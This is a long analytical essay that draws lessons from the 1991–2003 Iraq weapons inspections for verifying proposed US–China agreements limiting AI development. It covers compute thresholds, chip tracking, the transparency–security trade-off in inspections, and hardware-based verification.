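# Lessons from the Iraq weapons inspections for verifying international AI agreements

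## Iraq's inspections and the AI agreements now proposed

Between 1991 and 2003 the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to establish whether its government had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Few states have had to open themselves to foreign inspectors so widely or for so long. The inspectors destroyed most of what existed but could not prove that nothing remained. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to disarm Iraq, although it had already mostly disarmed.

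Some researchers, and more recently some people inside AI companies, want governments to agree on limits to AI development. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, do not trust each other, so an agreement between them would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. The Iraq inspections are relevant because they are one of the best-documented attempts to verify compliance by a government that resisted.

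### The inspections, 1991 to 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out early the next year. The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept the destruction or removal of all its chemical and biological weapons, all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. It had fifteen days to submit a declaration, an inspected state's own account of its prohibited or regulated items, sites and activities. The ban on its oil exports would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. Iraq accepted these terms within days, as the loser of a war, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would negotiate theirs.

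The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that already inspected civil nuclear sites around the world, with UNSCOM assisting. UNSCOM was a new kind of body that answered to the Council, borrowed most of its experts from national governments, and was responsible for both finding weapons and supervising their destruction. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, led it until 1997, followed by Richard Butler, an Australian.

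Through the 1990s, UNSCOM teams visited declared plants, oversaw the destruction of munitions and chemical agent, and put cameras and sensors in civilian factories that could return to weapons work. Iraq's government cooperated in some places and obstructed in others, delaying teams, withholding documents and revising its declarations several times. The Security Council responded with Resolution 707, in August 1991, which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure", and Resolution 715, that October, which approved a plan for long-term monitoring. Iraq refused to accept the plan until late 1993. By 1998 the IAEA had few nuclear questions left, but UNSCOM still had many about chemical and biological weapons.

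The arrangement broke down that year. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August and with monitoring at the end of October, then promised in November, under the threat of air strikes, to cooperate again. In December Butler reported that Iraq had not provided the promised cooperation. The UN withdrew the inspectors on 16 December, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back, and politicians later said, not quite accurately, that it had thrown them out. Disarmament inspections stopped for almost four years.

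In December 1999, a year after the withdrawal, the Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, became its head. UNMOVIC hired its own staff as UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had relied on people whom governments lent and paid. The Council also offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. Russia, China and France abstained, and Iraq rejected the offer, so UNMOVIC could not inspect in Iraq for its first two and a half years and instead trained inspectors and reviewed old files.

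American pressure after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the UN Security Council to adopt Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it "a final opportunity" to comply, and required a new and complete declaration within thirty days. Inspectors gained the right to enter any site immediately and without restriction, including presidential palaces, and to interview Iraqis in private or abroad. Inspections resumed on 27 November, and in early December Iraq handed over a declaration of some 12,000 pages.

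UNMOVIC and the IAEA then had less than four months to inspect. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as head of the IAEA, told the Council in March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix reported that his inspectors had found no stockpiles and that Iraq was cooperating better than before, but it had still not answered a list of old questions, and he wanted some more months to resolve them. The United States and Britain failed to win a further resolution authorising force. The inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had got rid of its undeclared weapons in the early 1990s.

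### What an AI agreement would limit

No state has yet accepted a treaty limit on how powerful an AI system it may build, so the AI side of this comparison consists of drafts, studies and a few diplomatic understandings.

A company trains a large AI model by having computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training and inference both require processing power, called compute. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The totals are so large that people give only the power of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP, which is a million billion billion operations. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids or monitors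 an activity.

The hardware needs a unit too, because chips differ in speed and new ones appear every year. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the performance of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

People worry about what AI models can do, but there is a case for regulating chips because they are easier to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) explains the reasoning best. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is a physical asset, which makes it easier to put under controls that an outsider can check. Specialised chips also far outperform other hardware, so a state that wants to cheat has few good substitutes. *An International Agreement to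 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), gives scarcity as a second reason. AI chips are expensive, frontier development takes thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated, so a verifier can hope to track new ones from the point of manufacture.

This is roughly why nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium rather than try to restrict knowledge of physics. The comparison is imperfect because a kilogram of plutonium is suspicious wherever it turns up, while a rack of AI chips may be doing something harmless, such as recommending films. A verifier must therefore learn what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

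*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper whose lead author is at the research organisation RAND, divides the verifier's task into two parts. The inspected state declares its large uses of compute, and the verifier checks that each declared use is what the state claims and that it obeys the rules. The verifier must then make sure that there are no undeclared uses. A known data centre might do work that its operator leaves out of the declaration, or the state might have an undeclared cluster of AI chips large enough to matter under the agreement. UNSCOM had much the same tasks in Iraq, where it had to test the state's declaration, watch known factories, and look for anything hidden elsewhere in a country of some 440,000 square kilometres.

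The claims a verifier would test can be quite narrow. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives some examples. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds verification systems, so it has an interest in the matter. An operator might want to prove that a set of chips is doing inference and no training, that the model running on them has passed certain safety tests, or that a training run is following code and data the parties approved in advance. In each case the operator would keep the model's weights and its customers' data private.

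### Three proposals side by side

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its staff argue that artificial superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues' draft of November 2025 is therefore the strictest of the main proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal everywhere. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

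These thresholds are deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and a threshold set too high could be disastrous. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both would have exceeded the limit several times over, and anyone could already download them.

At its peak an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits training, and a well-run training job might get half of that. One chip then does nearly 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,600 chip-days. That would take sixteen chips, the most that anyone could lawfully keep out of sight, about two years. The 16-chip cap therefore gives decent protection against the forbidden runs, but much less against unapproved runs in the monitored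 band, because sixteen chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A hidden cluster also need not be big, since a cheat with a thousand chips would have to hide them for only about twelve days to finish one illegal run, although a run of real military or commercial value would presumably be far larger.

To find existing chips, the coalition would combine intelligence and police work with mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (usually short-notice visits to sites suspected of undeclared activity). Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Under the draft, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later allow fewer inspections. The draft comes closer than anything else now under discussion to what UNSCOM had.

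Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in any agreement that rests on a FLOP count, which is that algorithms improve, so the same 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model each year. They would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, with interviews and whistleblowers among the means of checking. Limits on research are much harder to verify than a chip count, because a researcher with a good idea and a small computer leaves very little for an inspector to find.

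Baker and colleagues ask how states could verify whatever rules they agree on, rather than proposing a particular ban. Drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, they describe six "layers" of verification. One uses security features inside the chips to log what the chips do. Another places taps on the network between chips, so that a mutually trusted device can compare the traffic with the declared work. A third uses sensors that measure things like power use to check that the declared computations account for everything the data centre did. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that any one layer could verify compliance if states built it fully, and that several together would cover one another's gaps.

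With little preparation, states could start on the layers that involve people, but how well these work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Cheats could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems. The scheme also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. By the arithmetic above, 2,000 H100s over three months amount to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, some sixteen times the smallest run that MIRI would ban. States that adopted the MIRI limits would therefore need ways to detect smaller runs.

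Harack and colleagues cover the widest range of possible AI agreements, which they sort into five families. They judge how far states could verify each family today and after about five years of serious effort. Agreements to pool resources in a joint project rate well at both points. Agreements to share knowledge or chips are workable if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse. They judge rules on what data centres compute, the family to which the MIRI draft mostly belongs, to be unverifiable today but verifiable after the five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons are difficult to verify at both points because the devices move about and no military wants a rival looking inside them.

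The Oxford study adopts pessimistic assumptions so that these judgements do not depend on luck. It assumes that developers will learn to spread one training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so that small data centres need inspection as well as large ones. It also assumes that algorithms will improve quickly and that armies and intelligence agencies will run secret work on the same kinds of chips that the treaty covers. Harack and colleagues consider a two-part scheme feasible under those conditions. Engineers would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and the parties would jointly build and vet a separate data centre that could check confidential material without revealing it to anyone.

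| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Draft treaty with commentary | Study of verification methods | Study of possible agreements and their verifiability |
| What states would limit | Training above 10^24 FLOP, chips outside monitored sites, research towards superintelligence | Whatever rules on models, data and code they agree | Varies across five families of agreement |
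| Smallest activity in view | Runs above 10^22 FLOP; groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Thousands of chips for several months | Small data centres as well as large ones |
| Main means | Chip tracking, continuing physical access, challenge inspections | Chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Verification hardware in data centres and a jointly vetted data centre |
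| Readiness | Technically sufficient today, in its authors' view | Methods based on people first, technical ones after more research | Rules on data centres verifiable after about five years of effort |

Scher and colleagues at MIRI seem to contradict the Oxford group on readiness. The MIRI group believes its agreement would work technically if states adopted it now, while the Oxford group believes nobody can yet verify rules of this sort. Much of the gap comes from how much intrusion each group allows. If foreign inspectors may stand beside the machines, they can verify a good deal with present technology, but this would expose secrets, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. If a state insists on keeping its models and military work confidential, verification has to wait for hardware that does not exist yet. The Iraq inspections were at the intrusive end of that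 range, and even there the inspectors did not reach certainty.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Pressure for an agreement has come partly from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools that would let humanity deliberately pace automated AI development (the use of AI to build better AI). Amodo says the request's backers include leading figures from all the major developers. The letter does not specify who would inspect whom. The engineering is also at an early stage. Amodo's pilot consists of network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips, and another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms.

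In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made more detailed proposals in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The evaluators would be somewhat like resident inspectors. But a law of this kind governs how companies deal with their own government, and it would not let the United States and China see into each other's laboratories.

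The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and took the subject up again in 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the two governments discussed AI in their trade consultations for the first time, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but it produced a promise of further dialogue by November and of a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

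The two governments described the result in almost the same words, as the side-by-side texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. However, the White House text has "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text has "AI". This can mislead newcomers, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the whole technology, and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" has no special connection with superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Neither text mentions chips, data centres or inspection. Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War hotline, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In the terms of the Iraq inspections, the channel is a place for voluntary declarations that nobody is assigned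 to check.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue should include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports this remark and also that Trump said the same day he opposed strong regulation of the technology.

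The most definite outcome concerns weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved before either country launches any major military operation, and that AI should not act autonomously in such matters (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The account includes no means of verification, and a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would be hard to verify even with good will, because an outsider can't tell from inspecting hardware whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. The understanding is also similar to the weapons rules for which Harack and colleagues have the least hope.

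Trade policy could make AI chips harder to count. Three days before the summit, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to build up its own industry. If that effort succeeds, a growing share of the world's AI chips will be made in China, one of the two countries under inspection. A verifier counting chips as they left the factory would then depend on China's records or on a right to enter its plants.

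The newest attempt to fill the gap is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a 24 November academic paper from the Safe AI Forum with American, Chinese and European contributors. It discusses how the two countries might turn shared safety goals into concrete claims that each could check, and groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. According to the paper, these methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both governments would accept needs more research and testing. The paper is meant to support dialogue and is not binding. So far, inspection rights that would let one country's experts into another's data centres exist only in proposals such as MIRI's, and no government has adopted one.

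## Deciding what inspectors may see

Drafters of an AI agreement must decide how much the host has to show inspectors. Inspectors who see more are harder to fool, but they also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement, and their governments may use what they learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff explains why rival states so seldom limit their weapons. Iraq after 1991 is one of their main cases.

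### A floor and a ceiling on access

Arms control agreements are rare, even though they would save both sides the money they spend on an arms race. Coe and Vaynman think the difficulty is that letting inspectors in may make a state easier to attack. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

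Their model has two states, here called the host and the monitor. In each round the host may try to arm in secret, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, the monitor still detects it with probability τ, which rises as the host allows more access. The chance that cheating comes to light is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), and the host has no reason to cheat if

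δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the host would be with new weapons than after punishment, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is the reward that a cheat risks losing, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

In an invented example that leaves out the discount, S is 10, k is 1 and λ is one in ten. The monitor then needs at least about a 22% chance of catching a failed attempt if G is 40, and about 67% if G is 80. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises with the value of the forbidden weapon and with the speed at which the host could build it.

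A deal must also meet a security requirement, which sets a maximum on τ. Above that maximum, the monitor would learn so much about the host's defences that it would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. If each increase in access reveals a lot about those defences, the maximum falls below the minimum and no level of access will work, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

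In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat and even with imperfect monitoring. A device that keeps inspectors from seeing secrets unrelated to compliance may therefore help an agreement as much as one that catches more cheating.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what else the host keeps in the places that need inspecting. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on making them into bombs. Production requires a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without learning much else. A state could assemble bombs quickly at any of its military bases, so inspectors would have to enter many bases.

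### Why Iraq was a hard case

Iraq had already made chemical and biological weapons and had come close to making a nuclear one, and it kept the scientists who could start again. The United States could not monitor Iraq well enough from outside; it had missed much of the country's nuclear programme before 1991. Only very wide access for inspectors could have reassured Washington.

On paper, UNSCOM had that access. Resolution 707 required Iraq to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted entry to any site they chose, a standard often called "anytime, anywhere". Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, recalls in *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* that inspectors could do basically "anything, anywhere in Iraq" to account for the weapons and destroy them.

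Iraq's government kept other secrets in the places that inspectors needed to search for weapons work. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide such work, but he also lived there. The Special Security Organisation was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, and inspectors needed to question its officers and see its buildings because of the concealment. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

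Coe and Vaynman conclude that no level of access could have both convinced Washington and been safe for Saddam's government. They think that enough inspectors, staying permanently, would have convinced Washington, and they point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost. That example supports only half of their argument, because the Group could go almost anywhere as a result of the government's fall, which Saddam had feared inspections would help bring about.

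### Espionage through UNSCOM

Saddam had good grounds for this fear, although the evidence is stronger for some American operations than for others.

UNSCOM started the best-documented operation to learn how Iraq's security services were hiding things. According to Time, Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners for listening to the services' radios and mobile phones, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. The Clinton administration later confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the services' coded radio messages. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, summarises press reports that Washington gave Butler and Duelfer the parts of the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. American officials blamed Iraq for this, since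 the same institutions guarded both the weapons and the regime.

As Springer recounts in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Washington Post reported in March 1999, citing unnamed officials, that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM in 1996. The equipment was meant to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras in Iraqi facilities to its Baghdad headquarters, but the antennas also picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Time's *SPIES WILL BE SPIES*, the eavesdropping lasted three years and its purpose had nothing to do with prohibited weapons. UNSCOM's leaders said they knew nothing of a separate operation. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but said it was all to support UNSCOM.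 He would not comment on whether UNSCOM knew.

Information from the inspections also reached the people who chose bombing targets. According to an opinion article in The Intercept, the US Air Force later confirmed that planners had used UNSCOM's data for the air strikes of December 1998, many of them on targets unconnected with prohibited weapons. In the same article, Ritter also alleges that CIA officers on early inspection teams recorded the coordinates of factories that American missiles soon hit, and that Washington tried to use UNSCOM in a coup attempt in 1996. These allegations depend heavily on Ritter's own account, and Coe and Vaynman describe the contacts with coup plotters as reported, not established.

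A UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the arrangements that March. It recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions. It also wanted monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive than before. UNMOVIC later followed the panel's advice on staff, which made it harder for governments to place their own people in the teams, but the inspectors would still see the same palaces and offices.

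### What Saddam was protecting

Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, argued in 2016 that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s to protect Saddam's security apparatus. American officials at the time mostly assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and many analysts later thought that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq still had them.

Koblentz draws on records that American forces captured after the invasion and that researchers could consult at the National Defense University in Washington. The records include papers from the security services and tapes of Saddam's meetings with senior officials. Koblentz also interviewed former inspectors and used the findings of the Iraq Survey Group and the CIA. Coe and Vaynman, citing Koblentz, report that officials on the tapes discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the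 regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places such as palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organisation.

One incident fits this explanation very well. President Clinton justified the 1998 bombing partly by saying that Iraq had shut inspectors out of the ruling party's headquarters. According to The Intercept, the CIA later found that Saddam had been inside when the inspectors arrived and had kept them out to hide his location.

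The pattern of obstructed visits is weaker evidence of Iraq's motives than it first appears. From 1996 UNSCOM was investigating how Iraq concealed things, so it asked to visit the security services more often, and more confrontations were bound to happen there. The Special Security Organisation had also hidden weapons programmes earlier in the decade, so an officer who blocked a gate might have been protecting Saddam, old weapons files or both. The tapes cannot fully separate these motives either, because they record only what officials were willing to say in front of a dictator, at meetings whose recordings survived. But the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles that Iraq could have been hiding in those years, which counts strongly against the usual American interpretation.

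Koblentz's explanation also fits the early 1990s badly. In September 1991, Iraqi officials were protecting weapons secrets when they tried to stop inspectors from leaving a building with documents about the nuclear weapons programme. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on the same kind of captured records, gives more weight throughout to Iraqi leaders' fear that each new admission would bring more punishment, and to their growing belief that nothing they did would end the sanctions. The chapter finds good support for the regime-security motive only in the later 1990s, especially after 1998, when Washington was openly seeking Saddam's removal.

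The two accounts are compatible, but they affect how much one can blame on the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not endangered Saddam's government, he would have had no cause to resist them, however intrusive they were, and the war would not have happened. But if Saddam also thought that sanctions would stay whatever he did, Iraq might still have resisted inspectors who kept every secret. It is safer to conclude only that by the late 1990s Iraq had a strong reason to obstruct that had nothing to do with weapons, and that officials in Washington mostly failed to see it. If a government someday refuses to let inspectors into an intelligence agency's computer hall, that refusal will be poor evidence of cheating.

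### Access that both sides must accept

Duelfer calls UNSCOM's work coercive disarmament rather than arms control, because Iraq's enemies could resume the war if Iraq did not comply. Neither the United States nor China could impose inspections on the other without risking a nuclear war. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore start with much less access than UNSCOM had, and the two governments would bargain over each increase.

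In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections would also have created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the case as a warning for AI.

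Each government would also have to grant the other any inspection rights it demanded for itself. In talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study stealth technology and radar, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed more limited inspections. At Votkinsk in Russia, about thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory for thirteen years and watched what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

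Mutual inspection offers a protection against spying that Iraq, which had no inspectors in Washington, never had. If American inspectors spied in a Chinese data centre, China could expel them, withdraw from the agreement or have its own inspectors spy in the United States. But the threat of retaliation helps only if the victim notices the spying, and UNSCOM's own leaders said they had not known about the antennas. Spies could also gain more from a data centre than they could in Iraq. Anyone who copies a leading model's weights has the model, and expelling the inspectors afterwards won't get it back.

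Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm. The trade-off therefore does not depend on one side being weak, although under mutual inspection both sides have secrets to protect.

Past treaties give some idea of who would do the inspecting. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors did the work about 95% of the time, and inspectors from an international institution were used 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time. The treaties between two states also contained all ten clauses that forbade interference with national technical means (a state's own remote collection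 by satellites and similar systems) and all seven that forbade concealment.

The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and many of the treaties between two states presumably come from one relationship, between Washington and Moscow. It still suggests that if the United States and China made a bilateral deal, they would probably send their own people into each other's data centres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international organisation, but they have a treaty with many members in mind.

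A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off, because it would see everything and report only whether the host was complying. Coe and Vaynman cite UNSCOM as the reason to doubt this, since a host will worry that its rival has agents among the inspectors. Inspecting AI companies would add a staffing problem. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. People with the skills to inspect a frontier laboratory would also often have worked for one of its competitors, or hope to.

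### One data centre with three users

Suppose a data centre holds 20,000 H100-equivalents. A cloud company uses 12,000 of them to answer customers' questions, an intelligence agency uses 3,000, and a laboratory trains a model on the other 5,000. An agreement allows training but requires states to declare any run above 10^25 FLOP and let inspectors monitor it. The threshold is invented to illustrate the kind of rule that Daley considers. The laboratory reports that its run took twenty days and stayed below the threshold.

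At nearly 9 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, 5,000 chips do about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in twenty days, so the report is plausible. But if the agency's 3,000 chips had secretly been used too, the total would have been about 1.4 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The inspection therefore has to include the agency's hall, even though the agency has nothing to do with the declared run. Everything the inspector needs to know comes with information the host would rather keep secret.

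| What the inspector needs to know | Evidence that would help | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are | A physical count, checked against purchase records | How much compute the state could mobilise in a crisis |
| Which chips can work together | Cabling and network layout | Bottlenecks, and how the laboratory organises large training runs |
| When the chips were busy | Power readings and logs of use | The pace of experiments, breakdowns, and surges in intelligence work |
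| What the chips computed | Network traffic, or a re-run of sampled work | Model weights, training methods, customers' data and intelligence targets |

Some of these secrets would be embarrassing because they showed weakness. The British Admiralty objected to arms inspections in 1932 partly because its stocks of some war materials had run dangerously low, and foreigners did not know it. A government that had trouble getting enough AI chips might object to a physical count of them for the same reason.

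Daley uses a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to place AI computing between missile silos and biology plants. A big cluster of chips is easy to find, like a silo, but hard to interpret, like a fermenter that may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

The host could reduce the problem by moving the agency to another building, away from inspectors who came to see the laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from sensitive military sites for this reason. However, the agency's chips would still need monitoring, because 3,000 of them could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP on their own in about 39 days. A national security exemption would therefore allow the activity the agreement was meant to control.

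### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may escort inspectors, cover equipment, choose the route or ask for time to prepare. Iraq won some concessions of this kind in June 1996, when Ekéus agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive. The Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, complained in *Disarming Iraq* (2002) that such renegotiated restrictions had "watered down the effectiveness" of the inspections. Washington was arguing for tougher terms at the time. Given what is now known about the weapons, the restrictions probably hid little of importance, but inspectors could not have known that then.

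The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further to protect the host. Inspectors monitored Iran's declared nuclear sites continuously, but Iran could delay a visit to an undeclared site for up to 24 days while the parties argued. Coe and Vaynman defend the limits on access to Iranian military bases, arguing that Iran might have refused any deal that let its enemies identify bombing targets.

In the example, managed access would protect information that an inspector could pick up by walking around. The agency could switch off screens, send its analysts home and remove labels from the racks, and inspectors could still count its chips and follow the cables. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. They also would not show what the agency's chips had done the month before.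 Delay would help a cheat more than at a chemical plant, because an operator can stop a training run and delete its files in minutes. Daley would use managed access mainly to follow up on suspicions, and rely on automatic records for routine checks.

Power meters could supply such records without revealing anything about intelligence targets, but their readings are weak evidence. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power record could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the declared machines' capacity. An operator who deliberately matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. In this data centre, 41% would equal 8,200 chips, enough for a second run above the threshold in the same twenty days.

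Under the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, the undetectable share fell to 5.9%, or about 1,180 chips in the example. Those chips could still have added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the laboratory's run, just enough to push it over the threshold. One of the restrictions also lets the verifier rerun the declared work under known conditions. The intelligence agency would then have to hand over its programs and data to something the verifier trusted, so most of the added certainty comes from the kind of access that power metering was meant to avoid.

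### Neutral hardware and filterability

Engineers would like a machine that examines confidential material and shows the inspector only whether the rules were kept. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same idea for decades. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how inspectors under the INF Treaty used a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a stricter version for checking whether a warhead is genuine. The instrument would count neutrons in a few chosen time windows and never record a full spectrum, from which a physicist might work out the warhead's design.

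*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a similar approach for data centres. Network taps would turn the traffic between machines into short digital fingerprints called hashes. Nobody can recover the traffic from a hash, but anyone who later sees the traffic can check that it matches. The inspecting state would receive only the hashes, while the host kept the data. The inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to put the matching data into a sealed computer on site. That computer would output a result in a form agreed beforehand, such as a label of "training" or "inference".

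Each of the two states could supply its own devices, and the results would have to match, so the states would not need to trust the same chip. In the example, the agency could show, without giving an inspector any intelligence files, that its 3,000 chips had not joined the laboratory's run.

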